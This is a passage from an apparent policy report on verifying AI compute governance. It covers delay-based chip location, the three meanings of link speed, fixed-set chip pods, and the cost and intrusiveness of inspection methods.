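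Delay measurements can prove that two chips are in different buildings, but not that they share one. Suppose one chip replies within 1 millisecond to a landmark at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, and another replies equally fast to a landmark at the Atlanta site, 1,100 km away. The chips must then be at least 900 km apart. This makes the method useful for an export rule, which usually depends on the country a chip is in, but much less useful for a test that requires a "single datacenter".

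The method is close to practical use. Avellar and Grunewald report that developers have built a basic version for the H100, and that NVIDIA is working on one for its later Blackwell chips. They estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location verification for exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. But chips can reply only once they are installed and connected, so the method reveals little about chips in transit or storage. It is also poorly suited to data centres that stay disconnected from the internet for security. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* doubts that current chips protect their secret keys well enough for a treaty between rival states.

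### Checking link speed

Inspectors can start with the owner's network plan, which lists the switches, ports and cables and what each one connects. They can then compare it with the equipment on site. This is slow in a large building because a switch or network card has information only about the devices directly connected to it. Management software gives operators a fuller map, but *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that data centres use equipment and tools from different suppliers. It is unclear whether regulators could adapt them all.

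A plan can be wrong even when the operator is honest. *Towards Easy and Realistic Network Infrastructure Testing for Large-scale Machine Learning* (2025) reports that Meta traced poor training performance to switches with mismatched settings. While building their own test tool, the researchers found that congestion control was turned off on their switch. If operators can overlook such settings in their own networks, inspectors on a short visit will miss some too.

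Links between sites are easier to check than links inside a building because there are fewer of them. WhiteFiber's connection runs over 12 strands of fibre, whereas a large building has thousands of cables. Inspectors can count the transceivers at each end, or place a meter where the fibre leaves the site. The meter can record how much data passes without reading it.

A rule that mentions "link speed" could refer to three different quantities:

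| Quantity | Meaning | Example | How inspectors could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity | The most that the equipment at both ends can carry | 800 Gbit/s | Look at the ports and transceivers |
| Configured speed | The most that the current settings allow | 100 Gbit/s | Read the settings of the devices |
| Actual traffic | The data sent over a given period | 5 Gbit/s on average | Measure continuously |

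Installed capacity changes only when someone adds or replaces equipment, but an operator can change the configured speed at any time, so one reading gives little assurance about the following week. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes the same weakness in the 2022 limit on chip links, since chips could have "configurable" speeds that were adjustable after sale.

The traffic an inspector records depends on when and for how long they measure. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026), a paper on NVIDIA's networking equipment, explains that during tightly coordinated exchanges, chips working normally either send at full speed or send nothing. Each message takes on the order of 10 microseconds, too short for standard monitoring to capture. A 400 Gbit/s link that is busy a fifth of the time averages 80 Gbit/s, so it would fall under a 100 Gbit/s limit on average traffic even though it carries 400 Gbit/s whenever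 it is in use.

These difficulties are another reason why a link-speed rule should specify installed capacity. It is the only one of the three that an inspector can establish in a single visit, and it sets the upper limit for the other two. Traffic is better evidence for a joint-use rule like the one in MIRI's treaty. Heavy traffic between two sites is a reason to ask what they are doing, but sites with little traffic could still be working together, because low-communication training sends so little data.

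Inspectors also have to be on site to check the treaty's 25 Gbit/s limit. Parshall calls the limit "unenforceable at the time of sale", which makes sense because buyers connect the chips later. It can help inspectors decide whether known groups of chips belong to the same cluster, but it won't help them find unknown ones.

### The fixed set

An inspector would have less to check if the chips themselves limited their connections. In the fixed pod mentioned earlier, which a 2024 RAND report calls a "fixed set", the manufacturer authorises each chip to communicate at high speed only with the others in its pod. A protected hardware component checks the connections and firmware, and the chips stop working if they detect an unauthorised change. An inspector could then treat each pod as one unit, whatever building it was in.

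No chip with such a limit exists yet. Ansari, writing in April 2026, rates networking limits built into chips as "speculative", the lowest of four levels of readiness. The H100 already has fast links within a small group of chips, but nothing in it forces links outside that group to be slow. Engineers would also have to work out how large a pod should be, how to replace a broken chip in a sealed pod, and how to verify remotely that a pod is intact. Still, five of the eight proposals for international agreements or their verification that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed included limits on bandwidth or latency. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends developing the fixed set now, alongside more ambitious secure hardware.

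A version that uses external equipment is closer to being usable, and Ansari rates external limits on cluster size as near-term. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes pods of 128 chips behind special networking equipment with a physical switch. One position allows normal speeds of around 400 Gbit/s, and the other allows only about 1 Mbit/s. Inspectors and cameras can check the position of the switch without seeing any code or data. The proposal bases the low speed on Llama 3.1 405B:

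| Activity of one 128-chip pod | Bandwidth in each direction |
|---|---|
| Training, merging gradients at every step | 1,050 Gbit/s |
| Training with 10,000 times less communication | 0.1 Gbit/s |
| Proposed limit | 0.001 Gbit/s |
| Running the finished model for users | 0.0007 Gbit/s |

The limit is just high enough for serving text to users and would make even low-communication training about 100 times slower. But loading the model into a pod at this speed would take about 75 days, so operators would need a supervised period at full speed, perhaps every 48 hours. Ansari mentions a much looser limit of 1 GB/s (8 Gbit/s) outside the pod, from a BIS request for comment. That is about 80 times what the low-communication run in the table needs, so meeting it would not show that a pod was unable to take part in training.

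### Cost, intrusiveness and reliability

| Check | Main cost | Access needed | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Images and analysts | None | Most sites above about 10 MW |
| Grid data | Analysis of meter readings | Utility records | Steady loads above about 25 kW on their own meter |
| Delay of signed replies | Up to $12.5 million a year, plus firmware | A network reply from each chip | The rough region of an installed chip |
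| Site visit | Inspectors' time and travel | Entry to the building | Which chips are there that day |
| Network plan | Little | Confidential design documents | What the owner declares |
| Inspection of switches and cables | Time, which grows with the network | Entry to the building | Installed capacity |
| Meter at the site boundary | A device on every outgoing link | Permanent equipment on site | How much data leaves, but not why |
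| Fixed set | New chips or networking equipment | Checks that the pod is intact | Which chips can exchange data quickly |

Avellar and Grunewald rate both site visits and delay measurements as highly effective, but only the visits as invasive. Their ratings concern export controls, where knowing the approximate region is often sufficient. A test that depends on buildings or cables requires inspectors to enter the site, and BIS has few people to send. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the bureau in the 2027 fiscal year, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still not fully meet its needs. They suggest that BIS accredit private auditors, but no such system exists yet.

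The cost of inspection depends more on the number of sites than on the choice of criterion. Epoch AI counted about 25 sites above the 2023 order's threshold. Inspectors could visit each of them every year, and the team that counts the chips could also count the transceivers on the outgoing fibres. At a threshold of 16 chips, inspectors would spend most of their time searching hundreds of thousands of ordinary business premises before they could check any cables.
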